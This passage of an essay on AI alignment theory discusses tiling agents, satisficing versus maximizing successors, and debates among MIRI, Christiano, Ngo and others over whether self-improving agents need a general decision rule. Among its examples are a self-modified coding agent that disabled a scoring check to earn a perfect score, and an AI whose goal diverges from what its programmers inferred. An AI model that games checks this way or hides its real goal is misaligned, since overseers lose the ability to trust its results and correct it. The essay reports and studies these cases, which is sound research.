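The tiling theorems concern agents that choose the action or policy with the highest expected utility, so they mainly help the case for maximizing. The 2013 objection was that a maximizer cannot approve a successor without an upper limit on the value of every alternative. The assumption of faith in joint argmax supplies this limit for the modifications in the model, because it makes the agent value its own future choice at least as highly as any response it could force. The objection then applies to this assumption, since an agent with limited computing power may be unable to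 value a choice that accurately.

A satisficer can approve any successor whose estimated expected utility reaches the threshold, even if the estimate is well below the true value. If the threshold is 50, an agent that values its future choice at 65 when the true value is 70 can still leave itself unmodified. Probabilistic reasoning therefore makes it easier for a satisficer to approve a successor of its own kind, but the satisficer can still approve a wasteful one or a maximizer.

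For meliorizing, the most useful result is the first step of the unsigned note. Suppose a meliorizer knows that it undervalues its own future choices by at most 5. If it rewrites itself only when it expects to gain more than 5, then under the note's other assumptions it will not force a response just because it distrusts its later self. The margin would also make it reject real improvements worth 5 or less, and the agent needs a limit on its own error to set the margin.

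## Whether one general rule is needed

The tiling theorems apply to agents with an explicit criterion of action. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed that nobody could yet state a suitable criterion for a bounded agent that reasons with probabilities and builds successors, even in as little detail as the word "satisficing" gives. "Satisficing" specifies what kind of condition an action has to meet, but not the threshold, the utility function or the method of search.

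*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* does not claim that no general rule for a bounded agent exists. It also describes the Gödelian difficulty, the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates, as unlikely to stop people from building AI. A comment on the paper allows that people who can build an AI with the right goals may solve the logical problem as a side effect of other work.

### What a general rule would be for

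*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's case for this kind of theory. It argues that people should trust a very capable AI only if they know exactly what problem it should solve and why this particular system will solve it. The explanation has to wait until somebody builds the system, but researchers can already try to describe the problem.

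Those who think a general rule is needed take chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backward. No computer can finish this search, but the description gives programmers a target. When a program looks ten moves ahead and estimates the value of the position it reaches, the estimate approximates the result of the full search. Without Shannon's description, a programmer would know only that programs using such estimates had won games so far.

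The theory of maximizing gives a bounded agent no standard for deciding when to stop searching, because a maximizer with unlimited computing power never has to stop early. Bounded optimality does supply a standard, since a designer can ask whether another program would have scored higher on the same machine. But an agent choosing a successor usually cannot make that comparison, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a rule for this choice.

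A rule would also help people predict what a self-improving agent will keep doing. If a system becomes far more capable by rewriting itself, its effects depend on how well the original version judged its rewrites. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives this as the reason for studying how an agent reasons about its future versions.

Tests offer limited reassurance. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this result.

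Someone can accept all this and still doubt that tiling agents are the right place to start. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that there might be 10 billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI. Such an AI could resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. Research on any one model would then almost certainly be irrelevant. A defender of the paper replied that an exact model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can state precisely what it lacks, as they had done with AIXI. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it doesn't show that later steps will lead to a usable rule.

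### Whether a simple theory exists

The AI researcher Richard Ngo expressed a more basic doubt in 2018. He was sceptical of what he called "realism about rationality", the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with a precise equation. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo pointed out that human intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation anyone had built. One idea he associated with realism is that a given body of evidence justifies one particular degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.

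Some readers replied that biologists have an exact theory of fitness. They can define it as an organism's expected number of descendants and build mathematical models with it, even if nobody can calculate it from a list of traits. Bounded optimality is similar, since Russell and Subramanian define the best program in one line, although the program may be very complicated. So a simple standard can exist, but Ngo's doubt still applies to a simple rule that an agent could follow to meet it.

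Another exchange was about multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ steps. Methods that take about n^2.8 steps are more complicated, and those that take about n^2.4 are much more so. One reader concluded that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. Another answered that the simple method is enough if you only need the number of steps to stay below some fixed power of n. If decision-making is like this, there may be a simple rule for choosing reasonably well but no simple rule for choosing as well as a bounded agent can.

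Demski thought his own case for the research did not depend on realism. He expected researchers to learn more about ideal agents and had some hope that this would help people understand the AI they build, but he did not expect the results in time to affect real systems.

Ngo now accepts a view very close to the one he once criticized. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can inform technical research on AI. But nobody has yet stated such principles precisely enough for a bounded agent to use them to decide when to stop searching or which successor to approve.

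### Many rules for many environments

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the search for a single rule. In his account, good decision-makers have an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each of which works well in certain environments. *Human Heuristics for Autonomous Agents* (2008) uses the term "ecological rationality" for this match between a heuristic and its environment. With one heuristic, tallying, an agent counts the reasons for and against an option without weighting them. With another, the agent compares options on the most important feature and considers the next only if they tie. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) applies both heuristics to the design of an AI that assists people.

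Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic that ignores information can be more accurate than full calculation, as well as faster. For example, an agent with only a few past cases to learn from may estimate the importance of each feature so badly that it would do better to give them all equal weight.

The toolbox also needs a way to select the right tool. *Heuristics as conceptual lens for understanding and studying the usage of bibliometrics* (2018) points out that the toolbox is a framework, not a formal theory. To make it a formal theory, researchers would have to model how people select a heuristic for each environment and how perception and memory represent that environment. A rule for selecting heuristics is itself a general rule, and choosing it can restart the regress of decisions about how to decide.

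*Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) describes a practical answer, which is to compare heuristics on cases that were not used to develop them. The agent had to predict how guards and attackers would behave in a simulated conflict, so the researchers could collect plenty of cases. The method works if future cases resemble the test cases, but an agent about to build the first successor of its kind may have no comparable cases. Gigerenzer's approach therefore accounts well for familiar, repeated choices, but it leaves out the choice that most concerned Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

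### Whether the problem can wait

Paul Christiano doubts that researchers need to solve the problem in advance. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares people's goals and can estimate any quantity as well as they can. If the agent considers building a successor, the successor's expected effect on utility is another quantity to estimate. The agent will not predictably overestimate or underestimate it, so it can decide whether to build the successor without a special rule. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, people could leave it to a human-level AI.

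Christiano also thinks that fears about long chains of rewrites are exaggerated. Ten improvements of 30 percent each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the system could replace most of the earlier work. On this view, there may be only tens of important rewrites. If each rewrite carried an independent 1 percent risk of corruption, the agent's goals would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving ten rewrites, compared with about 37 percent for a hundred. A 10 percent chance of corruption is still high, but Christiano expects people to reduce it by testing new versions and using older versions to monitor them. He concedes that it is unclear how an agent learns that a source of judgments, including itself, is trustworthy.

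Soares and Fallenstein grant that an agent that reasoned perfectly about facts it had not yet computed would also reason well about successors. But they would check this case separately, because human designers make mistakes and so much depends on it. They also consider it risky to delegate a task before understanding exactly what it is, and they would not trust the job of making AI safe to an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers. Christiano's argument does not answer this last objection, because it assumes an agent with the right goals. It also assumes good estimates, but Tětek and colleagues found that slightly imperfect choices can lead to large losses if nobody corrects the agent.

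People had already argued about this on 27 October 2013, when MIRI discussed its strategy with three outsiders. According to the transcript (MIRI 2014), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell thought that researchers would be better able to solve the theoretical problems later, with more advanced AI to experiment on. Yudkowsky answered, according to the summary (MIRI 2014), that AI might by then be advancing too quickly for anyone to use the better tools.

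Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, disagreed that AI researchers generally recognized reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He thought statistical methods could be very robust and gave the example of the human brain, which can keep working after losing a part and has no small central component that makes all the decisions. Yudkowsky replied that humans hardly modify themselves, and put them at about 2 on a scale of self-modification from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent machine.

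Yudkowsky's main worry was that an agent's good behaviour in the past does not reveal its goal. Suppose an AI's goal is to produce smiles, and at first it can do this only by making people happy. Its programmers observe 10,000 successes and conclude that it wants people to be happy. Once the AI can produce smiling faces directly, it stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and now head of Anthropic, thought that an AI with such a crude picture of happiness would not work well enough to become dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood. He added that failed predictions can show an AI that a belief is false, but not that its goal is wrong.

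### Agents trained without a written criterion

In the same conversation, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, guessed that the fastest route to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The most capable AI agents of 2026 did come from machine learning. Developers train a large neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numerical settings to make it better at predicting text and doing tasks. They may give the finished agent instructions, but nobody has written down the condition an action must meet before the agent takes it.

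So people can build very capable agents without first settling on a general criterion for how an ideal bounded agent would act. This counts against reading Yudkowsky's chess analogy as a claim about building AI in general, but his post was about AI that keeps its goals while it rewrites itself. Soares and Fallenstein accepted in 2014 that people might reach superintelligence with heuristics they poorly understood, but doubted that anyone could then make such a system safe.

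Training follows a rule for adjusting the network, which is different from any rule the network itself follows when choosing actions. Because training makes small changes that tend to raise a score, it somewhat resembles meliorizing. The resulting agent could still behave like a maximizer, a satisficer, a meliorizer or none of these.

Test results may not show which rule an agent follows. Suppose every test offers a plan worth 20 and then a plan worth 90. A maximizer takes the second plan, and so do a satisficer with a threshold of 50 and a meliorizer that starts with the first plan and examines one alternative. All three get perfect scores. If a later problem offers a plan worth 60 before one worth 90, the satisficer stops at 60. It may also approve a wasteful successor that the maximizer would reject, and its developers could not have learned this from the original tests.

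More varied tests would distinguish these three agents, and developers can run such tests without a complete theory. Yudkowsky accepted that 1,000 successful trials justify confidence in the next trial, provided it comes from the same source. He objected that an agent that becomes much more capable, or starts rewriting itself, no longer faces the same kind of trial.

In Sakana AI's experiment, a self-modified coding agent got a perfect score by disabling the scoring program's check. This result gives some support to both sides. The misleading score fits Yudkowsky's worry, but the researchers noticed the problem, as Karnofsky and Steinhardt would have hoped. The experiment doesn't show whether people would also notice if the agent were much more capable than they are.

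Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would probably fear more capable successors for many of the same reasons that people fear more capable AI, and would therefore avoid creating them. If so, the lack of a reliable way to judge successors could slow self-improvement. Salib grants that some AIs might not recognize the danger, and people would most need to predict the behaviour of those AIs.

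Proofs may offer some assurance about an agent even if nobody knows its criterion for choosing. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a program should accept a change to itself only if the change comes with a proof. People could then prove that the program keeps certain properties however often it changes, for instance that no rewrite can delete the record of its actions. To prove that its successors will also choose well, they would first have to define what choosing well means for an agent that cannot examine every option.
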